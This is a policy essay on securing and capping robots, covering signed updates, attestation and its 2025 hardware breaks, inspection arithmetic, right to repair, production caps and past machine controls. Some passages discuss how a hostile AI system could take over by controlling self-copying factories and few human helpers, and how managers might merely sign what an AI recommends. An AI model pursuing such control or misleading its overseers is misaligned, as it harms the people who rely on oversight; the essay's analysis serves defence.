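The makers of a fleet's software have to balance speed against security when they decide where to keep these keys. A key on an internet-connected server can sign instructions for a particular vehicle within seconds, but an intruder can steal it remotely. A key kept offline in a safe is much harder to steal, but using it is too slow for everyday work. *Secure OTA Updates for Vehicles with Uptane* (2017), a set of conference slides, describes a solution with two separate repositories. The image repository, which uses offline keys, describes every genuine update. The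 director repository, which uses online keys, chooses which vehicle gets which update.

In a fleet of robots, the computer that installs software would accept a file only if both repositories had signed matching descriptions of it. Someone who stole the director repository's key could choose the wrong genuine update for a robot, but could not introduce new code.

Uptane also supports threshold signatures, which require a minimum number of keys to approve an update. If an update needs two of three keys, and each key has an independent 5% chance of being stolen in a year, the chance that a thief gets at least two that year is about 0.7%. In practice the thefts are unlikely to be independent, since one company may keep all three keys in the same building. *Securing Automotive Over Air Software Updates*, by the chip maker Renesas, notes that offline keys can also support extra safeguards, such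 as two-factor authentication.

None of this stops a maker that controls all the keys from signing a malicious update on purpose. A law could give one of the required keys to an independent laboratory, which would sign only after testing the update. This would go further than UN Regulation 156, under which an authority approves the carmaker's update system. Testing would delay urgent patches, though, and the laboratory's key would attract thieves.

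### From source code to shipped program

A laboratory also needs to know what software it is approving. A software bill of materials lists the components in a product, including those written by others. If researchers find a flaw in a common Bluetooth library, a regulator can search the lists and warn the makers that use it. But the maker supplies the list and could leave out a component, and the list would not reveal a new flaw in the maker's own code.

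Reproducible builds provide stronger evidence. Programmers write source code, which a compiler translates into the program that the robot runs. Compiling the same code twice can produce slightly different programs because of details such as the date or the folder name. A reproducible build removes these differences, so an independent laboratory can compile the source code itself and check whether the resulting hash matches the one in the robot's report. A match links the running program to source code that experts can read.

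Many makers will not show anyone their source code. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) proposes a way to check the code without revealing it. The maker puts the code into a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area of a processor that even the computer's owner should be unable to read or alter. Inside the TEE, a public build program compiles the code and signs a certificate linking the source code's hash to the finished program's hash. A public audit program tests the same code and signs a certificate linking the source code's hash to the test results. The regulator checks that both certificates concern the same source code and that the robot reports the finished program's hash.

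Imamura built a prototype of the auditing half, which ran a standard security scanner on Python code. This is much simpler than auditing a humanoid's full software. A maker could run twenty audits and show only the one its code passed, so Imamura advises the party relying on the results to specify the tests. The reliability of the result still depends on the quality of those tests. For example, a program may handle every random input that a testing tool tries but fail on one it did not try.

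### What a valid report leaves open

A robot that passes every check may still run software with a flaw that nobody has noticed. BlackLotus began with a bootloader that Microsoft had properly signed, and Unitree could also have properly signed the software with the Bluetooth flaws. Attestation helps once somebody finds the flaw, because the regulator can see which robots still run the old version.

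An intruder can also take over an approved program after it starts. Some attacks make the running program execute fragments of its own legitimate code in a harmful order. They change no files, so the program's stored copy still has the right hash. EdgeIR's *Cloud, edge computing need hardware-based security, NIST report says* reports that the US standards institute recommends separate hardware protections against such attacks. Linux can keep measuring files after start-up by recording the hash of each one it opens, as Imamura describes, but this would also miss an attack that exists only in memory.

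A hash can show that a robot's AI model has exactly the same weights as one a laboratory tested, so the laboratory's results apply to it. But a hash only identifies a file and does not guarantee anything about what the file does. Imamura repeats this point from the computer scientists Sadeghi and Stüble, who made it about ordinary programs in 2004. AI models are harder to assess because, while engineers can read a program's source code and reason about it, nobody can read billions of weights and predict how the robot will respond to an unfamiliar kitchen, or whether a hidden trigger will make it act dangerously.

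Frequent updates make it harder even to show that a robot is running software the laboratory tested. If a fleet receives a retrained model every week, the laboratory has a week to test each one. If each robot keeps learning on its own, every robot soon has a different hash, and no one can keep a list of approved hashes up to date. If a robot sends pictures to a model in a data centre, the robot's own report does not cover the computer running that model.

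The signing keys are a final weakness. Anyone who steals or misuses them, including a state or an AI system, can make any software look approved without having to defeat the checks.

### Forged reports from genuine chips

In 2025 two teams showed that people with physical access to a server could defeat the hardware behind attestation. In both attacks, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, the attacker places a small device between the processor and its memory. The attacks affect protected environments on Intel and AMD server processors. The TEE.fail researchers, from Purdue University and Georgia Tech, also obtained attestation keys that could undermine the protection of AI workloads on Nvidia's chips, according to SecurityWeek. The TEE.fail device cost about $1,000, according to a timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk.

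The main weakness is that the processors always encrypt the same data at the same memory address into the same text, so someone who watches the memory can recognise repetitions and gradually work out secrets. With a stolen attestation key, an attacker can sign a false report that appears to come from an uncompromised machine. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) explains that a fix would require new memory-encryption hardware and considers it unrealistic to wait for one. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigation, because its technology was never meant to resist physical attacks.

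Sakurai proposes a stopgap that proves who looks after the machine. A trusted organisation, such as a cloud provider, signs a certificate for the unique identity number of each processor in its guarded buildings. The verifier checks that the number in the attestation report matches the certificate. In Sakurai's tests this added about five milliseconds. Sakurai and Imamura work for Acompany, a Japanese company with a confidential-computing laboratory, so they have an interest in keeping the technology usable.

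This could protect the servers that run a fleet's AI model or audit its source code. It would do little for the robots, because they are in shops, homes and warehouses, where their owners have time to open them. The 2025 attacks show that a regulator should not treat a signed report as proof when the person holding the robot has a reason to cheat. Many robots use other kinds of hardware, so the attacks do not show that every robot's security chip is equally weak.

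### How many robots would inspectors have to open?

Physical spot checks are the obvious way to catch forged reports. An inspector picks robots at random, copies their software directly from the memory chips and compares it with what they reported. The odds follow the same arithmetic as the search for hidden modems. If a share p of all robots is altered, the chance that n inspections find at least one is

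1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The table gives the number of inspections needed for a 95% chance. It assumes that an inspector does one inspection a day and works 220 days a year.

| Share of robots altered | Inspections needed | Inspectors needed to finish in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 1 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 2 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | 14 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | 137 |

A small agency could therefore detect widespread cheating, such as a maker shipping altered firmware in one robot out of every hundred. If the agency inspects 299 robots and finds no altered firmware, it can be fairly confident that fewer than 1% of the robots are altered. That would still allow up to 50,000 altered machines among the world's 5 million industrial robots.

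The formula assumes a very large number of robots. IDC counted about 18,000 humanoids shipped in 2025, and one in 10,000 of those is about two machines. Inspectors would have to open about 14,000 of the robots to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the two.

It also assumes that an inspector always recognises an altered robot. If inspectors miss half of them, the number of inspections needed rises from 299 to 598. The sample must also be random, with no warning to the owner. Random checks are a poor defence against a spy who alters a single robot in a government ministry, so the ministry needs to inspect its own machines.

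Attestation and spot checks work best together. Attestation can cover every registered robot cheaply and finds ordinary problems such as missing patches. Inspectors can then concentrate on checking for falsified reports. Neither method covers unregistered robots.

### Doctorow's objection

All these checks restrict what a computer will run or reveal what it has run. The digital-rights campaigner Cory Doctorow argued in *Why it is not possible to regulate robots* (The Guardian, 2014) that rules on a robot's instructions would fail. He regards a robot as a computer that causes physical change. Engineers know how to build a general-purpose computer, which can run every program, but not one that can run all programs except those the law forbids. In practice, he argued, governments can only lock the machine and make it illegal to break the lock.

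Doctorow worried mainly that such laws harm owners. Anyone who knows about a flaw in a lock can use it to get in, so laws that protect locks discourage people from talking about flaws. Owners then don't learn that their cameras or passwords are exposed. A compulsory update service is also dangerous, because criminals or governments can take it over. His example was surveillance software, sold to police forces, that entered people's computers disguised as an iTunes update.

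He did support some regulation of robots, and suggested public review of their code, practical tests similar to a driving test, liability for bad programming, and conditions set by insurers. His column replied to a paper by the legal scholar Ryan Calo, who thought that robots raised new legal problems. Robohub's *As human laws grapple with robots, there are no easy answers* (2014) quotes Calo's view that robotics combines the easy spread of information with "the capacity to do real harm". This combination is a good reason to want stronger controls on robots than on laptops, but it does not make the controls harder to break.

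Once one person breaks the lock on a film, everybody can download the copy, but unlocking one robot does not unlock others unless the same method works on them, as it did with Unitree's shared Bluetooth key. This difference weakens Doctorow's comparison of rules for robots with copyright locks, which he said had not prevented copying at all.

Doctorow's argument also depends on who wants to break the rule. He accepted that engineers can protect a machine against outsiders, but called it "a fool's errand" to build one that thwarts its owner. Most owners want protection from hijackers and would welcome a way to see what their robots send to the maker, so secure boot and attestation can help with both problems. His objection is strong when a company wants to expand an automated factory beyond a legal limit, because the company would have plenty of time and its own engineers to break the lock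 on its machines.

### The right to repair

Right-to-repair campaigners object that if a robot runs only software signed by its maker, the owner depends on that company for every fix. An independent workshop may be unable to replace a broken joint because the new controller lacks the right signature. If the maker goes bankrupt, nobody may be able to patch the robot. This could happen to humanoids if the investment bubble feared by China's planners bursts.

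Strict locks can also make machines harder to recover. *The Dasharo Path to HSI-3* (2025), by the open-source firmware company 3mdeb, warns that some security measures make recovering a device difficult or impossible in practice. Locks also make it harder for security researchers to take apart hardware and software, which is how they found many of the flaws in Unitree's robots. A badly written law could make that research illegal.

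Part of the same conflict appears in RFC 9334, where Birkholz and colleagues say that owners must often be prevented from extracting or changing the attestation keys, because otherwise they could forge reports. They also list releasing an AI model only to a device that can prove it will hide the model from the customer, a use that mainly benefits manufacturers.

### Software that owners can check or replace

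Owners can use secure boot and still control their machines. The NSA explains that they can replace the standard keys with their own. A hospital could then sign only the software versions it had tested on its own wards, and an update signed with the maker's stolen key would not run. According to 3mdeb, which sells a device for setting up such keys, owner control also makes an attack less rewarding, because an intruder would have to steal a different key from each owner instead of one key from the maker.

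The hospital would have to keep its key safe and sign every security patch promptly. Large organisations can do this, but most households can't. An owner can also sign dangerous software, deliberately or because a criminal tricked them.

A regulator can let owners change a robot's software but require the robot to report the change. Coreboot, an open-source firmware, records in the TPM whether the owner has switched on developer mode, according to TianoCore's *Other Trusted Boot chains*. A robot could likewise let its owner install any software after pressing a switch inside the case, while keeping the attestation key out of the owner's reach. Its next report would show the change, so a shopping centre could refuse to let the robot among customers while a university continued to use it in a laboratory.

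This cannot prevent harm, because the robot can act before anyone reads the report. The hash of an owner's modified program is also not on any approved list, so the verifier cannot tell a careful repair from sabotage until somebody examines the code. And if insurers, landlords and cloud services all refuse robots with unfamiliar software, owners will be free to change the software only in theory.

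Another design would lock only the parts that can hurt people most directly. A small separate controller could limit the speed and force of the joints and run only signed firmware. The owner could replace everything else, including the AI model. Laboratories could examine a few thousand lines of safety code much more thoroughly than a whole operating system. To address the objection about repairs, the maker could leave the source code and a signing key with an independent body, which would release them to a successor if the company closed.

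The locked controller would not stop a robot from filming a bedroom or carrying a stolen parcel out of a warehouse. It also would not limit what a factory makes, since a robot can assemble forbidden goods at a safe speed.

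## Could the number of robots, or the growth of automated factories, be capped?

Even if every robot were secure, very large numbers of them could give enormous power to their owner or to an AI system that controlled them.

Davidson and Hadshar's research note *The Industrial Explosion* (Forethought, 2025) gives two reasons to worry about rapid growth. A country that led in AI and robotics could quickly gain a decisive economic and military advantage over the rest of the world. A hostile AI system could also overthrow humanity sooner, because many of the ways it might do so depend on controlling new factories and machines.

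In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a debate with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, Ajeya Cotra of the AI research group METR guesses that it takes tens of millions of people to sustain today's AI systems. She argues that if the number fell to thousands or hundreds, a few coerced people or willing helpers could be enough for an AI takeover. A production cap could slow that fall.

### Robot factories that build robot factories

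Forethought expects physical output to rise before robots can replace manual workers. AI systems would first direct people, watching and listening through phone cameras and microphones and advising them as they work. Forethought estimates that this could raise output about tenfold, with a factor of two from more productive workers, three from better-run firms and two from office workers moving to manual jobs. A cap on robots would not slow this stage, which needs no extra robots.

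In the next stage, machines would take over the physical work. A group of factories could together build copies of themselves, without any single robot having to copy itself. Some would make motors and gears, and others would make the machines that produce those parts. Each new factory could then help build more. Forethought also describes a later, much more speculative stage in which microscopic machines build almost anything.

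Forethought estimates the initial doubling time in two ways. One compares the value of manufacturers' buildings and equipment with the value they add in a year:

doubling time = value of physical capital ÷ value added per year

For American manufacturing in 2022, Forethought gives $5.4 billion of capital and $2.6 billion of value added, citing the US Bureau of Economic Analysis. The units must be wrong, because American factories employ about 13 million people and $2.6 billion would be only $200 per worker for the year. Both figures make sense in trillions. The error doesn't affect the ratio of capital to annual value added, which is about 2.1 years.

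Forethought then adjusts this result to about a year or less. Doubling could take longer than calculated because complex factories often take more than a year to build, and the calculation leaves out labour, which is roughly half the cost of producing new capital. But automated plants could run day and night, and AI management could shorten the doubling time by a factor of two to four.

The calculation also assumes that factories use all their output to make more factories. Most of that output now goes into cars, food, medicines and other goods. Growth this fast would require owners or governments to give up most of those goods for a while, which is easier to imagine in a war than in peacetime.

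The other method is to calculate how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. Forethought assumes that a robot could do three times as much by working around the clock, and that AI would double that by directing it better than an average worker. Its work would be worth $240,000 a year, so if it cost $100,000 to make, it would pay for itself in five months.

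Forethought at first considers a doubling time of about one year too short. The cost of a robot today includes a small share of the cost of a factory that may operate for ten years. If the number of robots doubled every year, each new factory would have to recover its cost in one year, so that share would be ten times as large. Builders would also need to finish factories in weeks instead of the usual one or two years. These problems mostly disappear at a doubling time of about two years, so Forethought raises the estimate to between one and two years. It then lowers the estimate to about a year again, because AI could replace the human planning and design work included in a robot's cost.

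Forethought trusts this method less than the one based on manufacturing capital. This method also uses today's wages, although millions of tireless robots would probably make manual work much cheaper.

Both methods assume that AI can control robots as well as people control their own bodies. Forethought calls the work a rough research note and has limited confidence in its conclusions. It puts the initial doubling time on the order of a year in one place and a few years in another. The number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double. Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have doubled about every two years when demand was high, so growth at that speed would not prove that factories were copying themselves.

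### How long machines will need people

Cotra and Lee disagree about when AI systems could keep themselves running and growing if every human died. Cotra thinks AI systems will more likely than not be able to do this within 10 years. Lee puts the chance at less than 10% within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, with a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens.

Lee's main practical objection is that robots need repair. A robot is not economically viable if its elbow motor wears out after a week, whereas a human body can work for decades. Six years before the debate, he saw Starship's delivery robots and expected them to be everywhere soon. They are simple boxes on wheels that carry lunches at four miles an hour, and they needed no major hardware breakthrough. The company has grown a lot since, but its robots are still not everywhere, and Lee suspects that maintenance and low profit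 margins are part of the reason.

He also doubts that robots can match human hands. Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* gives figures that support this doubt. An average man can lift about 20 kilograms with each hand, but the Shadow, an advanced robotic hand, can lift only 4. A human hand has around 17,000 touch receptors, and one of Unitree's robotic hands has 94 sensors. The magazine argues that AI could speed up the design of better hands, but engineers would still have to build prototypes and see whether the materials survived heavy use.

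Another obstacle is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that workers have never written down. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears but leaves the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks it could take the rest of humanity decades to restart the factories.

The remaining human work is also scattered. Somebody has to climb telephone poles, crawl under buildings to connect cables, and fix problems at a particular mine in Chile. Lee argues that even if robots did 99% of each job, people would have to be nearby to do the rest. When Cotra asks whether a few thousand people could support millions of robots, Lee says no.

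Cotra replies that AI limits today's humanoid robots more than their bodies do. She argues that because chip production is so valuable, companies will train AI systems on its unwritten skills, and that more capable systems could learn unfamiliar tasks by reading and experimenting. She expects general-purpose robots to handle the scattered jobs. A reader of Inference Magazine adds that people can learn to operate an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot within hours, so a very capable AI system should be able to do the same.

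Lee has the better evidence on how soon rapid growth could start, since humanoids still struggle when a part changes position and nobody has shown that they can maintain one another. Lee and Forethought disagree much less about how fast the number of robots would grow after that. Lee expects the step from a fully capable prototype to between 100 million and a billion affordable robots to take 10 to 20 years. Even starting from the 13,000 humanoids shipped in 2025, reaching 100 million in that time would mean doubling every 9 to 19 months. If Lee is right, regulators would have longer to prepare but would then face similar growth.

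### How often inspectors would need to visit

If the doubling time stays constant, the number of robots after *t* years is

N(t) = N₀ × 2^(t/d)

where N₀ is the starting number and *d* is the doubling time in years. Going from 13,000 humanoids to 100 million takes about 13 doublings. An undeclared plant that started with 1,000 robots would reach a million in ten.

| Doubling time | 13,000 robots reach 100 million | 1,000 robots reach a million | Growth between yearly inspections |
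|---|---|---|---|
| 6 years | 77 years | 60 years | 12% |
| 2 years | 26 years | 20 years | 41% |
| 1 year | 13 years | 10 years | 2 times |
| 3 months | 3.2 years | 2.5 years | 16 times |
| 1 month | 13 months | 10 months | about 4,100 times |

The starting number matters much less than the doubling time. Beginning with 52,000 humanoids instead of 13,000 would save only two doublings.

Inspections must therefore be frequent relative to the doubling time. Suppose each round of inspections has a 50% chance of finding the undeclared plant. The chance that the plant gets through ten doublings undetected is about 0.1% with one round per doubling, but 25% with one round every five doublings. Enforcement has to be quick too. If the plant's number of robots doubled every year and its owner delayed closure in court for two years, it would have four times as many robots when the case ended.

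The doubling time could also shrink. Forethought calculates that if robots became cheaper at the rate typical of the whole economy, their growth rate would double after every three doublings in their number. The undeclared plant would then reach a million robots in about five and a half years instead of ten, and the last doubling would take six or seven weeks. Forethought suggests that doubling times could eventually fall to days or weeks, because some animals, such as fruit flies and rats, reproduce that fast. But these animals are weak evidence about factories, which have to make far more kinds of parts.

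A legal limit on growth could use the same arithmetic. A cap of 12% a year would let the number of robots double about every six years. The world's stock of industrial robots grew by 9% in 2025, so that cap would not have affected the industry as a whole, but it would have stopped most of the growth in humanoids.

### Licences for robots, fleets or controllers

The simplest cap would require a licence for every robot. Makers would report serial numbers, customs officers would count imports, and remote attestation could help confirm each registered robot's identity. The law would have to define what counts as one robot, because a company could sell kits, put four arms on one base, or replace three slow machines with one fast one. Governments would also need a compulsory count, because private estimates of humanoid shipments differ widely.

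Licences are easiest to check when somebody sells a robot or takes it across a border. An automated factory that builds robots for its own use does neither, so inspectors would have to find out that the factory exists and then count the robots inside.

A fleet cap would limit how many robots one control service may manage. Auditors could check compliance by comparing the service's records with maintenance bills and network traffic. The cap would also limit the damage from hijacking, because an intruder who took over one service would control fewer machines. But an owner could set up ten companies that all used the same software supplier, so the rule would have to count fleets under common ownership or control as one. The cap would not limit the total number of robots unless the regulator also limited the number of fleets.

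Nevada capped Amazon's robotaxi company, Zoox, at 100 vehicles, but the limit was due to expire on 25 September 2026, according to Cadena 3's *Zoox, la compañía de Amazon, eliminará su límite de 100 robotaxis*. Zoox had only about 100 vehicles across four American cities, so the cap had barely begun to restrict it. In August, Nevada also approved permits that could let Tesla, Uber and Waymo bring up to 7,000 robotaxis to the Las Vegas area within a year.

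A regulator could instead license controllers, meaning the computers or AI systems that direct the robots. If a few data centres ran most robots, the regulator would have fewer things to count. But a single controller might direct ten robots or ten thousand, so each licence would need to cap the number of robots. Owners could also copy the software or run it on the robots' own computers, and inspectors would find hidden copies harder to count than computers in a known building.

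### Human approval for new capacity

The most direct rule against autonomous mass production would require human approval before a factory added a production line or raised its output beyond a set amount. A named manager, and perhaps a public official, would have to sign each approval. Inspectors could count production lines, machine tools and finished goods. Planning offices and electricity companies could alert them to new sites.

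A company could evade the rule by speeding up old lines or describing an expansion as a repair. It could also grow in steps too small to need approval. If increases of up to 10% were exempt, eight of them would more than double the factory's capacity. The limit should therefore apply to total growth over a year.

Approval also means little if the manager knows only what the AI system reports, because the manager might then sign whatever it recommended. Lee accepts that AI could in theory run a whole society through people with cameras and earpieces, a decade or more before robots could replace them. An independent engineer who visited the factory and checked its output would make approval more meaningful, as would a waiting period before construction.

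Requiring human approval would help prevent a factory from expanding because of a software fault or an AI system's decision. It would do little to restrain a company or government that wanted to expand its factories as fast as possible, because its managers would approve the expansion.

### Quotas on parts, energy and materials

Regulators could also limit parts that robots need and few companies make well. Candidates include precision gears, magnets, advanced chips and roller screws, which turn a motor's rotation into a strong push in a straight line. If each humanoid needed 30 precision gearboxes, a quota of three million gearboxes would allow 100,000 robots. Suppliers and customs officers could count these parts, much as they do for machine tools already under export controls. A magnet quota would need the cooperation of China, which supplies most of the world's magnets.

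The quota would also have to distinguish parts meant for robots from parts meant for other products, since cars contain magnets and machine tools contain precision gears. A company could get around the quota by stockpiling parts before it took effect or by taking gears out of old industrial robot arms.

It might also redesign its robots. Inference Magazine describes projects to improve robot hardware funded by ARIA, a British research agency. One replaces a gearbox with magnets, another uses clutches so that several joints can share a gearbox, and others are developing artificial muscles. Any of these could weaken a quota on gears if it worked and was cheap enough. Robots could also do without the best parts. Lee suggests that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could still do most tasks, perhaps if people gave other machines bigger knobs.

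Parts quotas would work best while robot makers still depend on outside suppliers, because a group of factories that could fully copy itself would make its own gears and screws. Chips would probably remain a bottleneck the longest, since chip factories need extremely complicated machines and much of the unwritten knowledge that Lee describes. But robots could use chips made for phones or cars, and limiting all of those would be very expensive.

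Electricity use is easy to measure, but it is hard to tell how much of it goes to robots. If a humanoid used 500 watts on average, a million would need 500 megawatts, about half the output of a large nuclear reactor. An electricity company would notice that, but probably not the half a megawatt needed by the first 1,000, and an owner could use private solar panels or generators instead of the grid. Factories and data centres also use electricity for many other purposes, so high use would give inspectors a reason to visit but would not prove a breach.

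Natural energy limits would not stop growth in time. Forethought calculates that 5% of the sunlight reaching the Earth could power 100 trillion humanoid robots if each used 100 watts, as a human body does. That is more than 10,000 robots for every living person.

A cap on common materials would be even less precise. A million 70-kilogram humanoids would weigh 70,000 tonnes, equal to about 0.004% of the steel the world makes in a year. Limiting steel tightly enough to restrict robots would first stop the construction of bridges, ships and houses.

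### Machines that need outside instructions

From 1999 the Foresight Institute, an American non-profit that promotes nanotechnology, developed voluntary guidelines for microscopic machines that might one day copy themselves. Under the guidelines, such machines should not be able to multiply in a natural environment. One suggested safeguard is to make them depend on a fuel or ingredient not found in nature, or on instructions sent from outside.

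The machines in an automated factory could likewise be built to start a batch only after receiving a signed file that specifies the product and quantity, such as 500 warehouse robots. The body that issues the files could add up the permitted quantities, and inspectors could compare the total with the parts used and the robots found.

This is harder to enforce in a factory, which has plenty of computer memory, than in a microscopic machine, which might have no room to store a full set of plans. The factory's owner could keep the plans from an earlier batch, remove the lock from the machines or reprogram them from scratch. Doctorow's objection to locks that work against a machine's owner applies here. An AI system that could design robots would not need the official plans.

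The law would also have to say who may issue the instructions. Forethought suggests that self-copying machines might take orders from AI systems, which would meet a simple requirement for outside instructions without involving any human. The factory wouldn't have to stay online to receive the files, because an official could deliver each one in person.

### The American limit on exempted vehicles

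The United States already caps the production of some robots, namely driverless cars that are exempt from federal safety standards. A car without a steering wheel or pedals can break these standards, which were written for human drivers. *Interim Part 555 Guidance and Enhanced Application Instructions* (2026) explains how the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the country's road safety regulator, can exempt such vehicles. To get a commercial exemption, a maker has to show that its vehicle is at least as safe overall as one that meets the standards. It may then produce up to 2,500 exempted vehicles a year for up to two years.

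NHTSA asks for public comments before deciding on an exemption and can set conditions on where and how the vehicles operate. The exemption's conditions apply for each vehicle's whole life. A maker can apply for renewal, and NHTSA can end an exemption that no longer serves the public interest. Companies that produce fewer than 10,000 vehicles a year can apply through a separate route if they would suffer serious economic hardship without an exemption.

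On 30 July 2026, NHTSA let Zoox deploy up to 2,500 robotaxis a year for two years, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*. Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026) calls this the first commercial exemption for robotaxis. The exemption covers parts of eight standards, including those for windscreen wipers, rear visibility and brakes.

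A fixed yearly limit prevents production from doubling repeatedly. At 2,500 vehicles a year, one maker would need 400 years to produce a million. But the limit applies to each maker separately, so 400 makers could together produce a million in one year.

Cars are also much easier to count than humanoids. They have identification numbers, their makers have to register with NHTSA, and they operate on public roads where police can stop them. No comparable system covers a humanoid that stays inside a private warehouse.

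The limit covers only vehicles that need an exemption, so a company can avoid it by meeting the ordinary standards. Waymo's robotaxis keep the traditional controls that Zoox left out, according to Cadena 3. *Musk's Robotaxis Under Investigation For Dodging Safety Standards* (Bode, 2026) reports that Tesla put its Cybercab into service in Austin without going through the exemption process, and that NHTSA is investigating.

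American officials have been trying to loosen the system. In June 2025 NHTSA kept the limit of 2,500 but promised faster decisions, after Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy accepted critics' complaint that the process took years. A bill introduced in Congress in February 2026 would have raised the limit to 90,000 and allowed five-year exemptions. It would also have approved a complete application automatically if the government did not decide within a year.

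The higher limit appears to have been dropped in May. The table of contents in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7389* (2026) lists no section on exemptions. The committee passed the bill without any major provisions on autonomous vehicles, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework For Commercial Motor Vehicles* (2026). Duffy tried again on 22 July, when he asked Congress to "lift restrictive deployment caps", according to Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026).

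The limit could also lose its effect even without a new law. NHTSA is updating its safety standards and says that individual exemptions "may no longer be necessary" once it finishes. Robotaxis that met the new standards would not count towards the 2,500.

The American system shows that a government can administer a numerical cap when it can identify each machine and its maker. It is much weaker evidence that a cap could hold back a successful industry. Zoox's yearly allowance is about 25 times the size of its fleet, and officials already want to raise or remove the limit.

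### What a cap would cost

A cap that kept useful robots from working would make the world poorer. Forethought argues that cheap physical labour could relieve hunger and disease and give everyone the material comfort that only the wealthiest have now. If a cap kept 100,000 robots out of use and each could do the work of one $40,000-a-year employee, the lost work would be worth $4 billion a year, or $24 billion at Forethought's figure of $240,000 per robot. The net loss would be smaller because nobody would have to pay for the robots.

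A cap would cause little economic harm today, because humanoids can't yet do much. The harm would grow as robots became more useful, so pressure to lift the cap would be strongest just as rapid growth became possible.

Slower growth can have drawbacks too. If humanoids doubled every two years instead of every year, there would be about 1.2 million after 13 years instead of more than 100 million. People would wait longer for help with care, construction and dangerous work, but they would also have more time to adapt and to find out whether inspections worked.

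A badly designed cap could mainly help existing companies. If a government gave licences to current makers, they could charge high prices while new firms waited for theirs. Auctioning licences would return some of that money to the public, but the largest buyers might outbid hospitals and small businesses. A country that imposed a cap alone could also lose factories to countries that refused one.

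Ordinary industrial robots should be exempt from any cap, because limiting them would raise the price of cars and electronics and do little to prevent autonomous growth. A narrower rule could cover only plants that use very little human labour to make robots or the main machines needed to build them.

A government could start by measuring how much human work those plants still need. Cotra wants researchers to map the whole AI supply chain, estimate how many people it depends on and track the number over time. Robot makers could likewise report the hours of human work that go into each robot. Suppose a plant made 1,000 robots a month with 50,000 hours of human work, or 50 hours per robot. If the figure fell to half an hour per robot, the law could require outside approval for any further expansion. Inspectors could check the reports against payroll and tax records, and companies that still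 relied on human workers would have to do little more than file them.

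## What do earlier controls on machines show?

Governments and manufacturers have already tried to restrict what several kinds of machine can do. Photocopiers will not copy banknotes, some machine tools lock after somebody moves them, and drones used to stop at the edge of restricted airspace. New York and California now want 3D printers to block attempts to make guns. The banknote control has lasted more than twenty years, but DJI has dropped its enforced drone limits in the United States, and the printer rules may never take effect.

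### Copiers that recognise money

A colour copier looks for a mark that central banks print on their notes, and stops copying if it finds it. In 2002 Markus Kuhn, a computer scientist at Cambridge, worked out that one such mark is a pattern of five small rings with a particular spacing. On some American notes, the rings are the zeros in tiny scattered numbers.

Image software looks for a digital watermark, a change to a banknote's artwork that is too faint for people to notice but detectable by a program. Currency News describes the watermark made by the American company Digimarc as the central part of the Counterfeit Deterrence System, which central banks introduced in 2004. The Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group (CBCDG) developed the system after the governors of the G10 central banks authorised the work in May 2000. The group now has 36 members, according to *About CBCDG*.

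The group gave the detection code to software companies for free. Adobe put it into Photoshop CS in October 2003, and the program would not open pictures of protected notes. Route Fifty's *Federal Reserve fights digital counterfeiters* (2004) reports that the Federal Reserve would not say how many companies used the code, because of confidentiality agreements. Adoption was voluntary, though the group's *Frequently Asked Questions* mentions that some countries were considering legislation or import restrictions.

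It is hard to tell how much counterfeiting the system prevents. The group says that overall levels are low, but it also calls the system one layer of protection among several, so special paper and inks may explain much of this. Anyone who knows about the check can easily avoid it by using a printing press, or older programs and open-source image editors that don't contain it. The system mainly stops casual counterfeiters, who would otherwise use an office machine.

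Central banks had an unusual advantage because they design the object they want to protect. They could add a mark to banknotes, so a copier only has to detect that mark, not analyse whether a picture looks like money. Holiday photographs don't contain the mark, so honest users rarely notice the check and have little reason to look for a machine without it. Banknote designs also change slowly, so a copier can recognise the same mark for years without an update.

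### Machine tools that lock when moved

In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, sold the Soviet Union large nine-axis milling machines that could shape ship propellers. Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, a Norwegian arms company, supplied the computer controls. The sales broke the rules of CoCom, a committee through which Western countries and Japan restricted exports to the Soviet bloc. Toshiba Machine got its export licence by describing the machines as a simpler model, and the authorities learned the truth only when an insider at a trading company wrote to CoCom in 1985.

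American officials blamed the machines for quieter Soviet submarines. The size of the machines' effect is disputed, because Soviet submarines were already getting quieter before they arrived. In 1988 the US Congress banned imports of Toshiba Machine's products for three years.

CoCom closed in 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, has 42 member states, which agree on a list of sensitive goods, but each decides on its own export licences. The list covers machine tools that meet set thresholds for precision and for the number of axes they can move at once. Fairly few companies make the most precise tools, which makes the tools easier for governments to control. But China, the largest producer of machine tools, is not a member, and Russia is.

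An export licence relies on a promise about where a machine will go, and officials can't easily check that promise after the machine leaves the port. Several makers, including DMG Mori and Mazak, therefore fit some of their machine tools with a relocation sensor. If the sensor detects that the machine has been moved, the controller stops it from running. The owner then has to ask the maker to unlock it, and the maker can first check where the machine is and who has it.

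The lock works because moving a machine tool that weighs several tonnes is rare and easy to detect. It does not stop a buyer from leaving the machine in place and using it to make missile parts. It also restricts the owner, so a factory with good engineers could try to disable the sensor or replace the controller.

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Western governments and Japan banned exports of many more kinds of machine tool to Russia. Journalists and Ukrainian researchers have since traced Western, Japanese and Taiwanese tools to Russian arms plants, using customs records and pictures from inside factories. Russia had bought many of these machines before the war, often legally, so finding one does not prove that anybody broke the ban. Others arrived through intermediaries in third countries. In January 2025 the American machine-tool maker Haas agreed to pay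 about $2.5 million to settle US cases over parts and services that reached blacklisted companies, some of them Russian.

Sales controls that start late have limited effect, as the machines already in Russia show. A machine tool can work for decades, and its owner can keep using it after a ban on new sales as long as they can find parts.

### Drones and their flight zones

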